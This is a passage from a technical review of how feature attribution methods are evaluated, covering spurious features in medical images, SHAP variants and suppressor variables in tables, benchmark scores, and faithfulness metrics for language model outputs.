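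They therefore looked for the cause in the training data. Their method finds the training images that most influenced a prediction, then computes a heat map on those images. In this example, it found an image of a sheep with a red square and highlighted the square. The comparison with Grad-CAM uses one illustrated case, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

The same problem could be serious in medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and a model can learn to recognise the condition by the drain. Such a model may miss patients who haven't yet been treated, and heat maps of their X-rays can't reveal that it relies on the drain, because those X-rays don't contain one. An examiner would have to look at heat maps for treated patients, whom the model diagnoses correctly.

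An explanation of the whole model avoids the need to pick the right image. *Attri-Net* (2024) presents a classifier for chest X-rays that produces a summary image for each diagnosis. In one test, the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to the training X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. The text was clearly legible in the summary image for that diagnosis and faintly visible in the one for oedema (excess fluid), where they had not planted it. They suggest that the two conditions occur together, so the text helped to predict both. The summary images are part of the model's design, so a hospital can't use this method to explain a classifier that it already has.

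### Searching for a suspected attribute

Some spurious features lie between known and unknown. A hospital may suspect that a model uses the patient's sex without knowing what in an X-ray reveals it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, designed a method called OSCAR for this situation. It compares three models:

- the model under audit, which detects fluid around the lungs;
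- a reference model for the same task, trained on equal numbers of women and men with and without the condition;
- a model that predicts the patient's sex.

OSCAR computes a heat map for every test image and every model, divides the image into regions, and ranks the regions by importance. The median rank of each region over all images gives one ranking per model. Regions that matter for the diagnosis should also rank highly in the reference model, so OSCAR first removes whatever the reference ranking can predict. If $e_{\text{audit}}$ and $e_{\text{sex}}$ are the parts of the other two rankings that remain, the result is the partial correlation

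$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}(e_{\text{audit}},\, e_{\text{sex}}).$$

A high value means that the audited model departs from the reference model in the same regions that reveal the patient's sex.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces. They biased the X-ray training data so heavily that sex predicted the label for 99.5% of the images, with nearly all the X-rays with fluid coming from women and nearly all those without it from men. The partial correlation was 0.76 to 0.92 on the X-rays, 0.89 on the brain scans, and 0.85 to 0.97 on the faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the suspected attribute was gender.

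The significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions of a smooth heat map usually have similar values, so the test probably overstates the evidence. In a more convincing second experiment, the correlation fell towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on the faces as Achara and colleagues added training images that broke the link between sex and diagnosis. They take the difference as a sign that the cue is diffuse in X-rays, where breast tissue casts a broad shadow, and local in faces.

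A simpler audit that checked only whether sex could be predicted from a model's internal features would have failed here. Sex could be predicted almost as easily from the reference model's features as from the biased model's. For one type of network on the X-rays, the AUROC was 0.909 for the reference model and 0.924 for the biased one. A model can therefore contain information about sex without relying on it for the diagnosis.

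OSCAR uses attributions but doesn't evaluate them, so if the heat maps are unfaithful, the audit is too. In an experiment that indirectly tests the heat maps, Achara and colleagues weakened the regions that OSCAR linked to the attribute, strengthened those it linked to the task, and measured accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst.

| Images and network | Before | After | After, with the weights in random places |
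|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The large improvement on the faces suggests that the method had found regions that mattered. The intervention achieved little on the X-rays, even though the correlations were nearly as high. Achara and colleagues suggest that this is because fluid doesn't always collect in the same place, so a single map for the whole dataset suits few patients.

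In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) address this by keeping a separate map for each image and grouping similar maps. They tested it on chest X-rays, skin lesions and tissue slides, and on ordinary images of faces and birds. One dataset could contain several patterns with different error rates, which a single average map would have hidden. The method still requires the examiner to name the attribute. Its maps also need careful reading, because a region can count as shared evidence when both models rank it lower than expected. Like OSCAR, the method uses attributions to audit a model and doesn't test which attribution method is best.

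Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) doesn't require a named attribute. It clusters the heat maps of many images, and a person then inspects the clusters for suspicious strategies in the model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) illustrates this with handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The heat maps formed two clear clusters, one for zeros the model recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

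Their study mainly compares ways of correcting a biased model, many of which require knowing which images contain the spurious feature. They used SpRAy to identify these images and found that it performed poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. Both are common in medicine. If only a handful of patients have a collapsed lung and no chest drain, their heat maps may be too few to form a cluster.

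### Overlap with an expert's outline

An attribution's overlap with an expert's outline measures its plausibility, so a low score can result from a faulty attribution or a faulty model. Suppose an X-ray contains both a lesion and a hospital tag.

| | Map highlights the lesion | Map highlights the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the lesion | Faithful, high overlap | Unfaithful, low overlap |
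| Model relies on the tag | Unfaithful, high overlap | Faithful, low overlap |

Overlap alone can't distinguish the two cases in the right-hand column. If the model relies on the tag, an evaluator who picks the attribution method with the highest overlap will reject the method that could have shown this.

The score also depends on a technical choice. An outline divides the image into inside and outside, but a heat map has a continuous range of values, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold above which a pixel counts as highlighted. If $A_\tau$ is the set of pixels above the threshold $\tau$ and $G$ is the outlined region, the usual score is the intersection over union:

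$$\text{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau \cap G|}{|A_\tau \cup G|}.$$

In an invented example, a lesion covers 10 pixels, and the map assigns each a value of 0.6. Ten pixels around the lesion have values of 0.4, one pixel on a scanner mark has the maximum of 1, and the rest have zero. At a threshold of 0.3, the map highlights 21 pixels, including the whole lesion, and scores 10/21, or 0.48. At 0.5, it highlights 11 pixels and scores 0.91. At 0.7, it highlights only the scanner mark and scores zero.

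*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) measured this effect on 500 photographs of skin lesions, 167 of them melanomas. The four leading methods included XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels.

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Area over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
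| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Plain Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranked fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, although its score didn't change. The three methods ahead of it fell below it as the threshold rose, because fewer of their pixels remained.

Aksoy recommends the area under the curve for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. This avoids picking a single threshold, but the result still depends on how a method scales its values. In the invented example, squaring every value would keep the pixels in the same order but lower the lesion's values from 0.6 to 0.36, so the score at a threshold of 0.5 would drop from 0.91 to zero. An evaluator can avoid this by highlighting a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 10%, but would then have to justify that share.

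Grad-CAM's area score also varied with lesion size, from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones. Part of this difference arises because large lesions are easier to hit. Aksoy's large lesions covered at least 14.4% of the image, so a useless map that highlighted every pixel would score at least 0.144 at each threshold, for an area of at least 0.13. Three of the seven methods scored lower than that on large lesions: plain Integrated Gradients (0.087) and two of its variants (0.096 and 0.121). Overlap scores from two kinds of scan are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluator also reports the score of such a map for each.

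Even the best methods highlight regions that overlap only moderately with experts' outlines. Aksoy cites a medical imaging study by Cerekci and colleagues in which the best methods highlighted the relevant regions with 41% accuracy. In Aksoy's own experiment, the classifier found only 60% of the melanomas, so it may not have learned to use the lesion well. Skin images also contain known spurious features, such as the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles.

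If a heat map centres on an ink mark, an evaluator can paste similar marks onto clean images and see whether the predictions change. If they do, the low overlap is at least partly due to the model. This check works for ink, tags and drains, but it is much harder for scanner type or a patient's sex, because the evaluator would need a realistic version of the same image from another scanner or a patient of the other sex.

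## Why are attributions for tabular data hard to score?

An evaluator can paste an ink mark onto a photograph of a mole without changing the mole, but can rarely change one column of a table in isolation, because the columns contain overlapping information. For example, waist circumference, weight and body mass index all measure much the same thing. If a model uses only one of them, the version of SHAP determines whether the others get any credit, as it did for body mass index in the health survey.

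Marginal Shapley values fill in unknown features from the whole dataset, which breaks the links between columns. Conditional Shapley values keep those links by using only values that fit the known features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two match only when the features are independent, which is rare in real tables.

### Two nearly identical columns

Suppose a model outputs the value in its first column, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both columns are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.95. In the row to be explained, both equal 2. Someone who knows only $x_2$ would expect $x_1$ to be 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.

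| Known columns | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1.9 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Each column can become known first or second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two changes it makes. The marginal version gives $x_1$ all the credit, 2 against 0. In the conditional version,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 1.9) = 1.05, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.9 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 2) = 0.95 .$$

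Both answers are correct, because the marginal version explains the model and the conditional version explains the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that a developer can use the marginal version to find out whether a model depends on weight or on body mass index. Chen and colleagues suggest using the conditional version to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out, but add that a simple correlation analysis can also do this.

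Common evaluations disagree about this row in the same way. Replacing $x_2$ with its average doesn't change the model's output, so a deletion test counts the conditional credit for $x_2$ as a mistake. A surrogate given only $x_2$ can explain 90% of the variance in the model's output, so a surrogate evaluator counts that credit as justified. Retraining without $x_1$ loses only 10% of the variance, because the new model uses $x_2$ instead, so ROAR makes the only column the original model uses look almost unimportant.

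The importance of a column over a whole table is just as ambiguous. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) separates three definitions: how much a column improves predictions on its own, how much it adds once all the other columns are known, and its Shapley value, which averages what it adds over every order of adding the columns. If the target is $x_1$ itself, the importance of $x_2$, as a share of the variance, is 0.90 by the first definition, 0 by the second and 0.45 by the third. An attribution that matches one definition will look wrong to an evaluator who uses another.

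### What each version costs

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) was an early criticism of the conditional version, which can credit columns that the model ignores. The marginal version's weakness is that it evaluates the model on rows that could hardly exist. In the example, it might combine $x_1 = 2$ with $x_2 = -1$, which is more than nine standard deviations from the value that $x_1$ implies. A linear model handles such a row, but a more flexible one may not, which is the out-of-distribution problem again. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated columns, where some of the rows needed for marginal averaging lie well outside the training data.

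The conditional version avoids such rows, but computing it requires knowing how the columns depend on each other. This dependence is usually unknown, so *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates it with models pre-trained on many tables. The estimates have no reliable margin of error. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), no known earlier method combined conditional values with valid confidence intervals.

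Estimation error matters if an evaluator uses Shapley values as the correct answer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the conditional and marginal calculations on a diabetes table, changing only the random seed. Two runs agreed on the three most important features 83.9% of the time with the conditional version and 77.0% with the marginal one. An evaluator who relies on a single run could therefore mark a method wrong because of noise.

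Some columns are computed from others, such as an age band from an age. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear model that uses both the source column and the derived one. Marginal SHAP treats the two columns as unrelated. When the calculation accounts for the source determining the derived column, half of the derived column's credit moves to the source, even though the model and its predictions haven't changed.

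### Columns that help only by cancelling noise

A column that is unrelated to the label can also improve a model's predictions. Statisticians call such a column a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can predict the disease more accurately from blood pressure if it subtracts the effect of age.

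In an invented version, half the patients are old and half of each age group is ill. Blood pressure averages 130. Illness raises it by 10 and health lowers it by 10, and old age and youth do the same. The model computes

$$f = \frac{\text{blood pressure} - 130}{10} - \text{age},$$

where age is +1 for old patients and −1 for young ones. The result is +1 for every ill patient and −1 for every healthy one.

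| Patient | Blood pressure | Output | Marginal credit: pressure, age | Conditional credit: pressure, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 110 | −1 | −2, +1 | −1, 0 |
| Young, ill | 130 | +1 | 0, +1 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Old, healthy | 130 | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Old, ill | 150 | +1 | +2, −1 | +1, 0 |

For the young, ill patient, marginal SHAP gives all the credit to age. A doctor could easily conclude that youth is a risk factor, but young and old patients are equally likely to be ill. Conditional SHAP still gives age half the credit.

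Removal-based scores support this misleading explanation. Replacing the young patient's age with the average lowers the output from 1 to 0, while replacing the blood pressure changes nothing, because it was already average. Retraining doesn't fix this, because without age a new model can only guess for the half of patients whose blood pressure is 130, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, prove that the problem is general for a linear model with two columns. The first column contains the signal plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, and the second contains only noise. The two noises have correlation $c$. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the first column, deleting the second raises the model's squared error by

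$$\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2 ,$$

which is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated (or there is no noise to cancel). The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative column, so keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem.

Wilming and colleagues find that plain gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor credit. A few methods do not, including Pattern, which scores each column by its covariance with the model's output. In the blood-pressure example, age has zero covariance with the output because the output is +1 for half the patients in each age group. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found that many popular methods performed poorly on simulated data of this kind.

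Whether it is an error to credit a suppressor depends on whether the attribution is meant to explain the data or the model. Haufe and colleagues require that a feature with nonzero importance be statistically related to the label, which is a standard for explaining the data. Someone explaining the model could reply that its formula contains age, so an attribution that omits age is unfaithful. Haufe and colleagues answer that the model uses age only to make its output independent of age, which is hardly what people mean when they ask whether a decision was "based on" age. If an audit finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex, for example, the attribution alone can't show whether the model is discriminating or removing the influence of sex from another column.

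The requirement also doesn't fully determine which attributions are correct. It allows credit for the unused duplicate in the two-column example, since that column is related to the target. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors are seldom completely unrelated to the label, which makes it unclear how much importance they should receive.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers have tried to settle such disputes by building tables for which they know which columns determine the labels. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes a flaw in earlier attempts. Suppose the labels depend on columns A and B, but columns C and D are correlated with A and B. A model may learn to use C and D instead and still be accurate. An attribution that correctly names C and D then fails the test, because the test counts only A and B as correct.

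OpenXAI, their public benchmark, avoids this by generating rows in well-separated clusters, with independent columns inside each cluster. They prove that an accurate model must then follow the known answer. But independence also removes the correlation between columns that makes real tables difficult, so a method could score well on the synthetic table and still handle correlated columns badly.

For real tables, the benchmark also compares attributions with the coefficients of a logistic regression. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes a competing explanation method, argues that this comparison treats one explanation as ideal for every row and favours gradient methods and LIME, which can recover the coefficients exactly. Suppose a lender's score is twice an applicant's debt plus the number of late payments, both measured from the average. For an applicant with average debt and three more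 late payments than average, marginal SHAP assigns 0 to debt and 3 to late payments, but the coefficients rank debt first. SHAP therefore fails the comparison, although it correctly describes why this applicant's score differs from the average.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) avoid the need for a known correct explanation. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it.

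They turn each explanation into one curve per column. A partial dependence plot is already such a curve, and it gives the average prediction if every row had a particular value in that column. Accumulated local effects (ALE) is a similar curve built from small changes, which avoids most unrealistic rows. For SHAP and LIME, they sort the rows into up to 20 bins by the column's value and average the attributions in each bin. To predict a new row, they read off each curve $c_j$ and add the results to a constant:

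$$g(x) = g_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

The score is the $R^2$ between $g$ and the model's own predictions on rows that weren't used to produce the explanation. It is 1 if $g$ reconstructs the predictions perfectly, 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average, and negative if it does worse. Only the constant $g_0$ is fitted, so there is no flexible second model that could make up for a poor explanation.

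They tested 13 real tables and 9 synthetic ones with four types of model. The table gives average scores on the real data.

| Source of the curves | Curves as produced | Each curve rescaled to fit | Values shuffled within each curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |
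| Model's average prediction in each bin, no explanation | – | 0.781 | – |

The last column shows that the score depends on what an explanation contains. In the middle column, where each curve can be rescaled, SHAP's lead over partial dependence falls from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of that lead came from the size of the effects rather than the shape of the curves. The last row is a control that averages the model's predictions in each bin. It scores within 0.042 of SHAP and above LIME, so much of what the curves convey is available without any attribution method.

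SHAP scored higher than partial dependence on 12 of 13 real tables, but slightly lower on all five synthetic tables with independent columns, by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer predicted the result on the synthetic tables. They prove that when columns are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary of a model that treats each column separately. They attribute SHAP's higher scores on real tables to dependence between columns. This is plausible, but real and synthetic tables differ in other ways too. The same comparison on synthetic tables with correlated columns would be more direct evidence.

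Correlation also affected some models much more than others. When every pair of columns had a correlation of 0.85, the partial dependence curves reproduced two tree-based models well (0.885 and 0.905), but a neural network and a support vector machine poorly (0.541 and 0.623). Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but haven't tested, that trees give moderate predictions even for impossible rows, while smooth models' predictions can be badly wrong.

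The reconstruction score doesn't show which of two overlapping columns should get the credit. The scores for marginal and conditional SHAP on tree models differed by less than 0.001. In the two-column example, the marginal version would score 1 and the conditional one about 0.98, because nearly identical columns are almost interchangeable for prediction. An explanation also doesn't score higher for describing interactions, so the score is a poor test for control-flow features.

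### Which scores notice a damaged explanation?

Selbæk and Hammer then tested the evaluation scores. They damaged explanations by known amounts and counted how often each score was better for the original than for the damaged version. They added random noise to each curve, with a standard deviation 0.5, 1 or 2 times that of the curve's values. In the most severe test, they shuffled the values within each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values.

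Besides their own score and infidelity, they included four other metrics. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their averages and compares the change in output with the group's total attribution. Max-sensitivity measures the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Complexity and sparseness measure how much an explanation concentrates on a few features.

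| Score | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Reconstruction | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Infidelity detected noise but usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer explain that infidelity mainly tests the size of attributions, which shuffling preserves. That would account for a result near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, but not for one well below it. Their explanation may also mean that infidelity did well on the noisy versions partly because noise makes the attributions larger.

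Complexity and sparseness scores were usually better for the damaged version at every level. Noise tends to inflate the importance of a few features at random, and both scores improve when importance is concentrated in fewer features. Neither score is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often report them beside scores that are, so a reader may assume that a better number means a better explanation.

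Max-sensitivity did well, but its success may be specific to this kind of damage. Noise and shuffling both make curves jagged, so the explanation changes abruptly between similar rows, which max-sensitivity penalizes. It would give a perfect rating to an explanation with the same scores for every row, even if the highest scores went to the wrong columns. Its nearly constant results across the four columns are consistent with this.

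The test is one of the few that evaluate scores on tabular data using explanations known to be bad. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that it favours some scores, including their own, because it damages the curves used to calculate them. It also covers only random damage, whereas misleading explanations in practice are more likely to look sensible, for instance by crediting a correlated column that the model ignores.

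### Image scores on table rows

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* applied existing scores to 32 real tables with 4 to 1,776 features. It compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (a general-purpose approximation of SHAP) and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. The models were logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method.

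One of the scores, Selectivity, removes features in order of importance, like a deletion curve. The Quantus toolkit provides it only for images, so the researchers reshaped each row into a four-dimensional array, the format of a batch of images, and treated each feature as a pixel. This is harmless if the score removes one feature at a time, but it would cause problems for a score that blurs pixels or removes square patches, because the order of columns in a table is arbitrary and neighbouring columns may be unrelated.

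Localisation scores, which measure overlap with a marked region, have no counterpart for tabular data because adjacent columns need not be related. An evaluator could compare an attribution with a doctor's list of relevant columns. But a heat map that just misses a lesion is still nearly right, whereas the column next to blood pressure could be a postcode.

The following averages are for models with an F1 score between 70% and 75%, on rows that all three models classified correctly. Faithfulness Estimate is the correlation between the attributions and the changes in output when features are perturbed.

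| Score | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.375 | 1.765 | 0.837 |

Feature Ablation's large lead on Faithfulness Estimate is probably circular, as the researchers suggest, because the method and the score both perturb features and measure the change in output. On Selectivity, the three methods score almost the same. LIME has the lowest Faithfulness Estimate but a much better sensitivity than Kernel SHAP, so a stable explanation is not necessarily accurate. The sensitivity figures may also be unreliable, because for models with an F1 score above 95%, LIME's average sensitivity (0.374) is higher than its maximum (0.344). This is impossible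 if both come from the same perturbations.

Complexity scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features. Part of this correlation comes from the formula, because the highest possible score is the logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.4 for the narrowest table and 7.5 for the widest. Complexity scores are therefore hard to compare between tables of different widths. The benchmark also contains no explanation known to be bad, so it can't be used to tell which of two conflicting scores is right.

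### Categories and blanks

Many models accept only numbers, so analysts often use one-hot encoding, which splits a categorical column into one yes-or-no column per category. Agarwal and colleagues note that this expands the German Credit table from 20 features to 60. If housing becomes "owns", "rents" and "lives free", only three of the eight combinations of yes and no are possible. An evaluator who removes "owns" by setting it to zero leaves a homeowner with no housing status, and one who sets it to the column's average creates an applicant who partly owns a home.

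The split also spreads a column's credit over several features. An evaluator can add up their attributions, but if the model contains interactions, the sum may differ from the Shapley value of the whole column treated as one feature. A top-three explanation may also include two features from the same original column.

Selbæk and Hammer's reconstruction score measures little on tables made up mostly of yes-or-no features. A curve through a yes-or-no feature has only two points, so it has no shape to get right or wrong. They excluded any table in which more than 60% of the features had only two values, including German Credit, so their results apply to tables that are mainly numerical.

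The 32-table benchmark also gives little information about hospital records, where missing values are common and often informative. On average, only 0.4% of the benchmark's values were missing, and it filled each blank with the column's median or most common value.

Missing values can even cause encoding. Suppose that doctors order a lactate test for half their patients, and that 30% of tested patients die, compared with 10% of untested patients. An explanation shows pulse and lactate when there is a lactate result, and only pulse when there isn't. If pulse is uninformative, a reader who sees only pulse and uses just its value would estimate a 20% risk of death. A reader who knows how the explanation selects features would infer that the test wasn't ordered and estimate 10%. Showing lactate as "not measured" would avoid this. A surrogate evaluator also needs separate codes for "hidden by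 the evaluator" and "never measured", or it can't distinguish them.

### Columns that contain the outcome

Tables often contain columns that reveal the label, such as a debt-recovery fee in a table used to predict loan defaults. This problem is different from label leakage, where the explanation method has access to the label. If the model relies on the fee, a faithful attribution should rank the fee first, and a good evaluation should give that attribution a high score even though the model is useless for new loans.

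A leak may be less obvious when it comes from data preparation. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) measured how much several preparation mistakes inflate a model's apparent accuracy. One mistake involved target encoding, which replaces a category with the average outcome of its rows. Sharma added a purely random category with about five rows per value and computed the averages before separating the test rows, so they included test outcomes. This raised AUROC by an average of 2.42 percentage points across eight tables. In a follow-up with logistic regression, the increase was 5.87 points with about two rows per value and 0.61 with fifty. Filling blanks with medians from the whole table made almost no difference, but Sharma had deleted those values at random, so the blanks carried no information.

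Sharma's random category would make a useful planted feature for testing attributions, though Sharma didn't compute any. The category has no real connection with the outcome, so an expert would call it irrelevant. But the inflated AUROC suggests that the models relied on its leaked version, so an attribution should highlight it. A surrogate trained on the same faulty table would learn the leak too, so it would show that the column matters but not why.

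### Encoding in real tables

Selbæk and Hammer, Agarwal and colleagues, and the 32-table benchmark all evaluated general-purpose attribution methods, and none tested a detector of encoding. Ellinson and colleagues came closer with their credit-card table, but they tested the selectors, not whether an evaluation detected encoding.

STRIPE-X needs each selection of features to recur often, so tables with few features would suit it in that respect. The Pima diabetes table in OpenXAI has 8 features and 768 patients. There are 56 ways to select three features, or about 14 patients for each if the selections are equally common. German Credit has 1,000 applicants and 1,140 possible selections of three from its original 20 columns. One-hot encoding raises that to 34,220 selections, far too many to learn from 1,000 rows.

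Correlated columns also make encoding easier to disguise. An explanation could show waist circumference when a model predicts death and body mass index when it predicts survival. Both columns look medically reasonable, and they are so similar that EVAL-X would give this explanation about the same score as one that always shows waist circumference. STRIPE-X should penalise it because the choice of column reveals the prediction, but only if its second model can learn that choice from the available rows.

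## How can an attribution be scored when the output is generated text?

A classifier returns one probability for each class, so an evaluator can remove a feature and measure how much one class's probability changes. A language model generates a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Before scoring an attribution, the evaluator has to decide which part of the answer to explain and what counts as a change in it.

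### Which output, and which change?

The smallest unit to explain is one token. In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) note that a generator needs a separate attribution for every token it writes, whereas a classifier needs only one per input. Their first test avoids most of this work by using prompts that each lead up to one predictable word. One prompt mentions a flight to Japan, adds a distracting sentence about a dream and ends with the writer staying in the capital, so the model should continue with "Tokyo". For open-ended answers, they score every fifth token and average the results.

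In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of questions and explained only the first token of each answer. This suits their example, where the answer is "leaves". If a model instead began with "The process takes place in", explaining the first token, "The", would reveal little about the evidence behind the answer. A whole sentence is often a better unit to explain because it makes a claim that the prompt can support.

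One way to measure change is to hold the original answer fixed. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer, the model's log probability for the whole answer is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The evaluator removes part of the prompt and computes the sum again for the same words. No random sampling is involved, but the result depends on exact wording. With a shorter prompt, the model might prefer "His birth year was 1990" to "He was born in 1990". The original sentence would then become less probable although the meaning was the same.

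The alternative is to generate a new answer from the reduced prompt and compare its meaning with that of the original answer. This needs only the text, but two answers can differ by chance, and the comparison usually requires a second model. The same choice arises when computing attribution scores. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) compares several ways of turning output text into a number. It removes the top-ranked tokens and records the fall in log probability and in two automatic measures of how well texts match, BERTScore and BARTScore.

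### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency remove or keep each selected word whole, regardless of differences in the words' attribution scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed soft versions for text classifiers, called Soft-NC and Soft-NS. These set numbers in a word's embedding to zero at random, with a probability that depends on the word's attribution score.

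They tested each metric by counting how often it preferred a real attribution to a random one for the same text. The rates were 0.529 for Soft-NC and 0.462 for Soft-NS, compared with 0.394 and 0.349 for their ordinary versions. Only Soft-NC exceeded the 0.5 expected from choosing at random, and only slightly. Ties may explain part of the low rates, because the formulas turn some differences into zero and the count leaves out ties.

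Zhao and Shan adapted the metrics to generated text. They found that the probability of one particular token was too sensitive to be useful, because almost any disturbance of the prompt brought it close to zero. They therefore compare the model's whole distribution over the next token before and after the disturbance, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_v \big(\sqrt{P(v)} - \sqrt{Q(v)}\big)^2}.$$

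The sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Let $P$ be the distribution for the full prompt and $P_0$ the distribution when every embedding is zero. Let $s_i$ be the attribution score of word $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For $P_{\text{keep}}$, each word survives with probability $s_i$, and for $P_{\text{drop}}$ with probability $1 - s_i$. Then

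$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; H(P, P_0) - H(P, P_{\text{keep}})\big)}{H(P, P_0)}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(P, P_{\text{drop}})}{H(P, P_0)}.$$

Higher is better for both.

Zhao and Shan used these metrics to compare eight attribution methods on six models. Their method, ReAGent, replaces random groups of tokens with substitutes proposed by another language model and measures how much the target token's probability falls. It came first in 17 of 18 average scores.

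### Higher scores for keeping more words

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that both metrics depend on how large a method's scores are, as well as on which words it ranks highest. If a method's average score is high, the evaluator keeps more of the prompt when computing Soft-NS and drops more of it when computing Soft-NC, so both results can rise even if the explanation is no better.

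They demonstrated this on film reviews with the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average, their own method Grad-ELLM kept 62, and six other methods kept between 8 and 21. Grad-ELLM had the highest Soft-NS at 0.138, followed by the random scores at 0.132 and the other six methods at 0.032 to 0.089. Soft-NS therefore failed to give a poor score to an explanation known to be bad. The bias was less visible in Soft-NC, where the random scores ranked in the middle.

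Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average reaches a common target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. A power below 1 raises the scores and a power above 1 lowers them, but the order of the words stays the same.

As an invented example, take the four-word prompt "Japan's capital city is", which a model continues with "Tokyo". Method A gives the words scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. Method B gives them 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, so it wrongly ranks "city" and "is" highest. Method A keeps 1.26 words on average and method B keeps 2.8. For a target of one half, both must keep two words, so the exponents have to satisfy

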